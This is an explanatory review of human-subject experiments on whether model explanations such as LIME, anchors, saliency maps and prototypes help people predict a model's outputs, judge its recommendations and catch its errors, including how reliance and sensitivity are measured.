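# Do Model Explanations Help People Make Better Decisions and Catch Errors? The Evidence from Human-Subject Experiments

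## What a model explanation is and what it was expected to do for people

A model explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced an output, given to people along with that output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops these explanations, hoped that explanations would lead people to follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Computer scientists and psychologists have tested this in controlled experiments with human participants.

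Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked crowd workers to decide whether each of fifty beer reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories), built on the neural language model RoBERTa, recommended an answer and gave its confidence. For some participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had counted most towards the recommendation. If the recommendation was "positive" and the highlighted words praised the beer's colour, the participant still had to decide whether to agree. The classifier was right on 42 of the fifty reviews, so someone who always agreed would score 84%, close to what people managed without help. To beat that score, a participant had to overrule the classifier on some of its eight errors without overruling it too often when it was right.

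### Kinds of explanation

The highlighted words come from a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. Bansal and colleagues computed their scores with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME only has to run the classifier on inputs and record the outputs, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals.

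To explain a classifier's prediction for a beer review, LIME first represents the review as a list of words, each present or absent, regardless of which features the classifier itself computes from the text. It then makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy to get a probability of "positive". Finally, it fits a small linear model that gives a handful of words a weight each, so that the weights of the words left in a copy add up to approximately the classifier's probability for that copy. Copies that keep more of the original words count for more in the fit.

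In symbols, let *x* be the review, *f* the classifier, *z* an altered copy, *z′* its list of present and absent words, and *g* the linear model. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. A cap on the number of words with a non-zero weight keeps the explanation short enough to read.

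Suppose a reviewer writes that a beer "pours a beautiful amber" and "tastes of wet cardboard". If the model rates copies of the review without "beautiful" as much less positive, that word gets a large positive weight. If it rates copies without "cardboard" as more positive, that word gets a negative weight. The same procedure works on a patient's record. In an example from the LIME paper, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

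The weights describe the classifier's behaviour only near one input, and they can be inaccurate even there if its output changes in a very non-linear way around that input. Some reasons also cannot be expressed as the presence or absence of particular features. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent image patches can explain. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that the random sampling adds further uncertainty.

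A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn over it as a heatmap. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed one from the derivatives of an image classifier, a network that gives each photograph a score for every category. The derivative of one category's score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Pixels with a large derivative, positive or negative, appear bright on the map. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for every pixel.

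*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, illustrates them with a photograph of a lighthouse in which several methods highlight the regions that mattered most for the label "lighthouse". Such a map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not how the network uses them. If the top of the tower is highlighted, the network may be using its shape, its colour or its contrast with the sky.

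Word weights also don't show which other sentences they apply to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give the example of "This movie is not bad", which a neural sentiment classifier labelled positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in that sentence, and a reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". The paper instead explains the prediction with an if-then rule, called an anchor. Here the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the classifier outputs "positive". A rule's precision is how often the classifier gives the same output on altered sentences that satisfy the rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all altered sentences to which it applies. Because short rules tend to cover more sentences, the algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until the precision is high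 enough.

*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) shows a four-word anchor for a restaurant review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. A reader learns nothing from this anchor about another review that contains only three of the four words. Anchors also work on tables. For example, a rule might be that the model predicts a bad loan if the applicant's credit score is 649 or below. The method is still widely used as a baseline for feature attributions, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

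Example-based explanations show people other cases. In the nearest-neighbour form, a system given a photograph of a bird might retrieve the most similar training images for the person to compare with it. A prototype model classifies a case by comparing it with stored prototypes. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal built one for *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). A neural network turned each film review into a vector, compared it with forty prototypes for each class and chose the class of the closest one. Participants saw that prototype. Comparing the review with it was part of the model's computation, but this is not necessarily true of similar cases that a system looks up after the classifier has finished.

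A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. They hold every other variable constant and favour the smallest change that flips the decision, but add that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the smallest one. They intended these explanations to help the applicant understand the refusal, contest it or get a different answer next time. Hase and Bansal tested a related kind of explanation on people studying a classifier. It showed a film review changing one word at a time until the label flipped, with the classifier's margin between the two labels at every step.

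Written rationales justify an output in sentences. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that could produce reasonable rationales for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One of them therefore condensed the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most, and made up a supporting argument in the same tone for every wrong option. Language models now write such rationales. They can also produce a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer, though nothing guarantees that it does, whereas a rationale written after the answer cannot.

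All of these explain a single output, whereas an explanation of the whole model describes general patterns. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast the reasons for one rejected loan application with the key features governing the formation of galaxies. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation for the same network. In addition to the saliency maps for particular photographs, they generated an artificial image for each category that maximized the category's score. Explanations of single cases can also be combined to describe the whole model. The LIME paper includes a procedure that selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features the model uses most.

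### Faithfulness and persuasiveness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output, and persuasive to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called persuasiveness "plausibility" and complained that researchers often measured one property and claimed the other. They gave the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its explanations can be persuasive without being faithful, because they sound like good human reasons but may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They thought this could be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying reasons are the ones the model used.

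A faithful explanation can also be a bad argument, a distinction that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) draws too. If a classifier called a beer review positive because of the brewery's name, a faithful explanation would highlight the name. That would convince nobody that the review is positive, but it is what someone checking for errors needs to see. An explainer tuned to please its readers would hide the problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of persuasiveness an ethical issue for AI explanations.

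It is hard to establish whether a given explanation is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that each used at most ten known features for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. The features a large neural network uses are not known in advance, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model, so validation remains an open problem. Inspecting the explanation does not settle the question either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

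An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the classifier works. An experiment on decisions therefore measures whether an explanation is useful, but showing that it is faithful requires separate evidence.

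### How an explanation was supposed to catch an error

Researchers hoped that when a model got something wrong, its explanation would show a bad reason, and the person would notice that the reason was bad and reject the output. Ribeiro and colleagues described a doctor who decides whether to accept a flu prediction by comparing the symptoms behind it with what she knows of medicine. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued more generally that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound. In 2023, Chen and Talwalkar's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* listed this among the field's standard promises, both for experts deciding whether to follow a prediction and for developers looking for models that rely on accidental patterns in their data.

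In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A person with no knowledge of machine learning can see that the word has nothing to do with religion.

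But a label can be correct even when the reason for it is bad, and at 94% accuracy, most of the classifier's labels on such messages were correct. A person who rejected every label that rested on "Posting" would mostly have rejected correct ones. Researchers call rejecting a correct output underreliance and accepting a wrong one overreliance. The highlighted word did reveal a weakness of the model as a whole, which was 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects.

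The chain can also fail in the other direction. A beer review might praise the colour at length but end with the reviewer pouring the glass down the sink. The classifier relies on the praise and wrongly labels the review "positive". The highlights accurately mark the praise, so the participant finds nothing to object to in the explanation. To catch the error, the participant has to read the review itself, including the last line.

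A person who correctly rejects a model's recommendation may still choose a wrong answer. When there are only two labels, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but on an LSAT question with four options, a participant who recognizes the flaw in the argument for the recommended answer must still find the correct answer among the other three.

### Three jobs

Experimenters have given people three jobs to do with the help of explanations. The first is to predict the model's output, such as the label a classifier will give a new film review. A model's simulatability is how well people can do this, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tasks to measure it. The second is to judge a single output, as the participants with the beer reviews did. Chen and Talwalkar describe a professional version, in which fraud analysts saw a model's score and approved or declined online purchases. The third is to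 find a fault in the model itself, such as its reliance on message headers, before anyone uses it.

People who are good at one of these tasks may not be good at another. For example, a participant may know that the classifier will label a beer review "positive" when it is full of praise for the colour, but still not know whether the reviewer liked the beer. Müller makes a similar distinction in the saliency-map studies between tasks about the AI and tasks about the image.

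People who supervise AI systems have to approve or reject individual outputs and look for faults in the model, often on cases that no test has covered. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations could help with safety because, for a complex task, nobody can list in advance every situation in which the system may fail.

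## How an experiment measures the effect of an explanation

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers compare the decisions of people who saw it with those of people who did the same task without it. The result depends on which cases the researchers choose, how often the model is wrong on those cases, what the second group sees, and how the researchers score the answers.

### Choosing the cases and the model's accuracy

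Every case needs a known right answer so that researchers can score the decisions, and the task has to be hard enough for help to matter. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers short descriptions of real people. Some participants predicted whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, and others predicted whether a person in a census had a high income. The two possible answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50% on average. Participants averaged 66% across all groups, which left room for a model to help or mislead them.

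Researchers then decide how often the model will be wrong. Alufaisan and colleagues drew fifty cases at random for each participant, and their models were right on about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead picked visual puzzles so that everyone with help from a model saw six right outputs and four wrong ones. This prevents one group from doing worse than another just because it received more wrong outputs.

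When a model is very accurate, researchers have few errors to study, and participants can do well by always agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the model was right 87% of the time, unaided people 51%, and people with the model's help 75%, so participants would have done better by always agreeing with the model. An inaccurate model makes more errors, but people may treat it differently from one that rarely fails.

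Some errors are also easier to see than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked ratings that a system of language models had given to teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors among the ratings, and the experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. An error detection rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate in another group that faced the same errors.

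### The comparison groups

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups so that the groups have similar skill and motivation on average. A full design has four groups, and each comparison between groups isolates the effect of one factor.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Model's output against no help | The effect of the recommendation |
| Output and confidence against output alone | The effect of knowing the model's confidence |
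| Output, confidence and explanation against output and confidence | The effect of the explanation |
| Any group with help against the model alone | Whether the person adds anything to the model |

To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs to compare people who see a model's outputs with explanations to a prediction-only baseline, a group that sees the same outputs without them. A comparison with people working alone can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the outputs. If a model is right 84% of the time and unaided people 65%, anyone who copies the model will improve, even if the explanations are gibberish.

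Alufaisan and colleagues compared people who had no help, people who saw only a model's prediction, and people who also saw an explanation, with fifty people in each group. The explanations were anchors, the if-then rules that Ribeiro and colleagues devised. On the income cases, both groups with help were significantly more accurate than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On the reoffending cases, none of the groups differed significantly. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but there was no evidence that explanations increased this difference. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, it would have been reasonable, but mistaken, to conclude that explanations improve decisions.

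If only the group with explanations sees the model's confidence, any gain might come from the confidence. Bansal and colleagues therefore showed it to their baseline group too, since most models can supply it and it tends to be lower when they are wrong. An experiment can also test whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. In the hotel-review experiment, one group saw a heatmap with random highlights. If such a heatmap changes decisions as much as a real one, people are not using the information the real one gives about the model.

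### Pay and the scoring rule

Most participants are crowd workers, and a flat fee rewards them for finishing quickly, so researchers often add a bonus for correct answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers. Of the 88 that described the pay, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus, and researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts. A bonus can also discourage blind agreement with the AI. Bansal and colleagues paid an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying a classifier that was right 84% of the time.

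The way participants are paid also affects which mistakes they try to avoid. Suppose that in a hospital, accepting a wrong output does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A doctor should then accept an output only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. In an experiment that pays equally for every correct judgement, the threshold is 50%. Rejecting an output with a 70% chance of being right is therefore the better choice in the hospital, but it lowers a participant's expected pay in the experiment.

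Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call decisions flawed only if participants had the information that a perfectly rational person would need to find the best decision. Participants must know how the researchers will score them. They also need some idea of how common each outcome is and how the model's outputs relate to the outcomes. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only ten met this standard for at least one group of participants.

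By their argument, the usual measures can also misclassify good decisions. If the forecast makes rain likely, taking an umbrella is a good decision even if the day stays dry. Similarly, accepting a wrong output can be reasonable when nothing on the screen could have revealed the error, but the standard count still records it as overreliance. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the best score anyone could get from the information shown, with and without the explanation. Value-of-information analyses start from this calculation.

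### The measures

Suppose a model is right on *R* cases and wrong on *W*, for a total of *N* = *R* + *W* cases. Let *A* be the number of right outputs that people accept and *B* the number of wrong outputs they accept. Let *C* be the number of wrong outputs that people reject and replace with the right answer.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Underreliance | 1 − *A*/*R* |
| Overreliance | *B*/*W* |
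| Error detection rate | 1 − *B*/*W* |
| Error recovery rate | *C*/*W* |
| Judgement accuracy (outputs rightly accepted or rejected) | (*A* + *W* − *B*)/*N* |
| Team accuracy (right final answers) | (*A* + *C*)/*N* |

Detection equals recovery, and judgement accuracy equals team accuracy, when a task has only two possible answers. The measures in each pair can differ when there are more options, since people can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

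People may also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the system's rating contained a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was correct. The supervision would have looked much better in an experiment that recorded only the flags than in one that recorded the final ratings.

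Overreliance and underreliance can both change simply because people become more willing to agree. To separate willingness from the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, researchers use a measure from signal detection theory, called sensitivity or *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*A*/*R*) − *z*(*B*/*W*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The theory assumes that each output seems correct to the person to some degree, and that the person accepts it if that degree exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that these impressions form one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong outputs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines *d′* as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When *d′*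 is zero, the person cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. Lowering the threshold makes the person accept more of both but does not change *d′*.

A second number, *c*, describes the threshold and equals minus the average of the two *z* values. A negative *c* means that the person tends to accept. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated *d′* and *c* from the data of earlier experiments, including sixteen conditions that they classified as including explanations. They found no clear overall pattern in the effect of explanations on either number.

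When a participant sees only a few errors, *d′* needs a correction. Someone who accepts all eight wrong outputs has an acceptance rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong outputs accepted and 1 to the number shown, so this participant's rate becomes 8.5/9, or 94%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction.

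### An invented example with 100 cases

In this invented example, a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. One group of people sees its answers without explanations, and another sees them with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
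| Judgement accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 80% |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 20% |
| *d′* | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 |
| *c* | −0.77 | −1.24 |

The explanations led people to accept four more right outputs and four more wrong ones. These effects cancelled out, so accuracy alone would not show that the explanations had any effect, but the error detection rate fell by half. Neither group achieved complementary performance, because the model alone would also have scored 80%.

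The fall in *d′* shows that the explanations made people worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept outputs in general. If people had kept their original sensitivity of 1.03 and only lowered their threshold until they accepted 95% of the right outputs, they would have accepted about 73% of the wrong ones, but they accepted 80%.

The two groups have equal accuracy only because the model is right 80% of the time. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the model were right on 95 of the 100 cases, accuracy would be 87.5% without explanations and 91.25% with them, and the explanations would appear to help. If the model were right on only 50 cases, accuracy would be 65% without explanations and 57.5% with them, and the explanations would appear to do harm. Real people might change their behaviour as a model got better or worse, but we can still learn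 little from a change in team accuracy unless the researchers also report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately. This matters in practice because a model that was accurate in testing may fail more often after a distribution shift, which is a change in the kind of cases it receives.

Now suppose each question has four options. The group without explanations still rejects eight of the twenty wrong outputs but finds the right answer to only five of those questions. Its error detection rate is still 40%, but its error recovery rate is 25% and its team accuracy is 77%.

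### Proxy tasks and ratings

Decisions are hard to study, so researchers often ask people to predict the model's output instead, or to rate how much they trust the model and how helpful they find the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from these measures also hold when people make decisions.

In one experiment, people looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on six of the plates. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI supposedly classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognized. Either kind could expose an error. For example, a photograph of churros with chocolate might appear beside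 pictures of sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, or a list might include avocado and bacon when the plate held beets and apples.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Most (62%) said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates, and they also trusted it more.

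Another 102 people did the decision task, and 65 of them saw explanations. Participants did not know the fat content and had to judge it with the AI's help. This time, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with lists of ingredients. When it was right, the figures were 78% and 81%, which did not differ significantly. Accuracy in the proxy task did not differ between the explanations, and a designer who relied on the ratings from the decision task would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

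Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People cannot predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a plate of food can glance at the recommendation and move on. They also asked eleven people to think aloud during the decision task. Eight of them preferred explanations that showed similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. Eleven people, most of them graduate students, are too few to establish this, but the result suggests that asking people to think aloud can change what an experiment measures.

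Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two online experiments and got the same main results. The experiments involved only one kind of decision and two kinds of explanation, so they show that ratings and proxy tasks can mislead, but not how often. Predicting the model's output is still the right task for testing whether people understand the model, and ratings may indicate whether anyone will want to use it.

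### Leaks and unbalanced cases

Some explanations give away the answer participants are supposed to work out. Suppose people must predict whether a classifier labelled a hotel review "fake", and the words counting towards "fake" appear in red. A participant who sees mostly red can name the label without learning anything about the classifier. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) avoided this by showing highlights during practice and removing them for the test. They also set a test review after every two practice reviews, because participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment had struggled to remember what they had learned by the time of the test.

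In a decision task, the way an explanation is written can give away whether the output is correct. If researchers write careful arguments for right answers and clumsy ones for wrong answers, people can catch errors from the prose alone. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the arguments matched in tone, which guarded against this.

An unbalanced set of cases can also make an explanation look better than it is. If all of a classifier's errors are negative reviews labelled "positive", a participant who leans towards "negative" will catch many of them without understanding the classifier. Any explanation that makes people answer "negative" more often will then seem to improve error detection. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose a set of reviews in which their classifier wrongly answered "positive" as often as it wrongly answered "negative".

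The position of the errors also matters, because a participant who sees the model fail early may distrust it from then on. Buçinca and colleagues put the wrong outputs at the same six positions for everyone, three in each half of the session. Each half used a different kind of explanation, and the order varied between participants.

### Small samples

Because models are usually right, an experiment collects far fewer observations about errors than about decisions overall. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each group had twenty people who each saw four wrong outputs, giving the group eighty chances to catch an error. The groups' error recovery rates ranged from 16% to 38%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

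If the true detection rates in two groups were 40% and 20%, and all eighty judgements in each group were independent, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a true difference of ten points. The real margin is larger, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Alufaisan and colleagues planned for 300 participants to have more than an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on accuracy, but they could still have missed a smaller one.

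Small samples can also make an effect look more certain than it is. In the food experiment, accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The simulated AI alone would have scored 75%. Unlike Alufaisan and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from adding explanations to recommendations. But the group that saw only recommendations had just nineteen people, and the statistical test appears to treat the 2,016 answers, rather than the 84 people who gave them, as the units of observation.

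### Showing everything at once or in stages

In a one-stage design, participants see the case, the output and the explanation together and answer once. When they agree with the model, they may have chosen the same answer without it. Berger and colleagues found that people and models disagreed in about a third of cases, averaged over ten datasets, so most agreement is weak evidence of reliance. When the output contradicted a person's own judgement, the person switched to it only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept the original answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

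In a staged design, participants answer on their own, then see the model's output and may revise their answer. In one of their studies, Cohen and colleagues added a further stage, showing the explanation only after participants had responded to the output. Researchers can then compare each person's answers across the stages to see whether they changed after the output or after the explanation.

But answering first may also change how people use the model. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to give a preliminary answer before seeing the recommendation. An explanation shown last may have less influence, because the person has already decided twice. The results of a staged experiment may therefore not hold in a workplace where the output and the explanation appear as soon as someone opens the case.

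### How few papers test explanations on people

Most research on explanations includes no such experiment. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation by people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

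The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. The abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper, which reports experiments with more than 1,600 people, uses the term "user studies" and none of the required phrases. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on lay participants may be unnecessary. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the share would still be only 7%.

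Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many tests only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one contained obvious mistakes.

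## Can people predict what the model will do?

A person who understands how a model works should be able to predict its output for a case they have not seen it handle. Simulatability experiments test whether people can do this. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, illustrate the idea with a linear classifier, which people regard as easy to interpret because they can work out its output for any input. In these experiments, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

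### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output after a specific edit to the input. With the beer reviews, people doing forward simulation would predict how the classifier will label the next review. In counterfactual simulation, they would predict whether a review it labelled "positive" will stay positive once "beautiful amber" becomes "murky amber". Forward simulation requires a general idea of what the classifier responds to, while counterfactual simulation only requires knowing what matters in this review.

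*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the counterfactual test in symbols. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's output for it, *x′* the edited input and *e* an explanation of *y*. A predictor *P* answers first without the explanation and then with it:

*ŷ*₁ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*)

*ŷ*₂ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*)

The explanation has helped if *ŷ*₂ matches the model's actual output for *x′* more often than *ŷ*₁ does.

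### Ruling out leaks and guesses

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a test in which people predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. Hase and Bansal objected in 2020 that many explanations reveal the output, and designed an experiment in which explanations could help only by teaching people something about the model.

The explanations covered two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right on 81% of test cases. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right on 83%.

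The forward test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction. Then, without looking back at the examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. Next, they reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. None of the explanations were for test inputs, so they could not reveal the answers.

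In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, then repeated the task on the same items with explanations of the original predictions. A program made the edits at random, for instance by replacing a few words of a review with related ones.

When a model is right on 80% of cases, anyone who knows the right answers can predict its answer 80% of the time without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduced this strategy's success rate to 50%. Half of the edited inputs kept the original prediction, so always guessing "no change" would also succeed 50% of the time. Participants had to answer every item. Otherwise, a method whose explanations apply to very few inputs might have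 scored well on those few.

Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics took the tests in person after training. Ten of them returned for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. Altogether, Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 39 tests.

### What the explanations added

Hase and Bansal compared five methods: LIME, anchors, the prototype model, the decision boundary method (the series of edits that ends in a flipped label) and a composite of these four. Before seeing any explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% of the time on census records. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The columns for reviews and records each combine both tests, and the columns for the two tests each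 combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Of these twenty changes, only LIME's gain on census records (*p* = .014) and the prototypes' gain in the counterfactual test (*p* = .032) are statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in twenty would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so neither result is very secure. The other eighteen changes have margins of error of about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit.

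Colin and colleagues objected that everyone answered first without explanations and then with them, so a gain might come from practice. Practice alone probably added little, since accuracy barely changed with several of the methods.

One item from the counterfactual test shows why an explanation might help people predict the effect of some edits. The classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. Since the edit kept the positive words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, a reader could infer that the label would stay positive, and it did. Five of the six answers from people with LIME or prototype explanations were right, up from three of six.

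The classifier also labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the anchor didn't apply to the new sentence. LIME listed all three changed words, but their weights were too small to suggest that the edit would change the label. Only seven of thirteen answers were right. Hase and Bansal concluded that better explanations would have to distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary.

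Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. LIME and the composite received the highest ratings, although the composite did not clearly improve participants' predictions on either kind of data. On film reviews, the estimated effect of a rating of 5 rather than 4 ranged from 2.9 points fewer correct answers to 5.2 points more. The experiment provided no evidence of a link between ratings and usefulness, but a modest one remains possible.

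### Where the model looks and what matters there

Saliency maps have had mixed results in the same kind of test. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image classifier would report a cat or a horse in each of fourteen photographs. For each photograph, participants could consult twelve similar ones with the classifier's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but never for the photograph they were making a prediction about. Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (*p* = .045). Adding the classifier's numerical scores made no significant difference.

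Neither group did well. The classifier reported the animal in ten of the fourteen photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, although participants had no way of knowing this.

The maps did affect what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. Among people who saw maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among people who saw no maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting, even when these affect the output.

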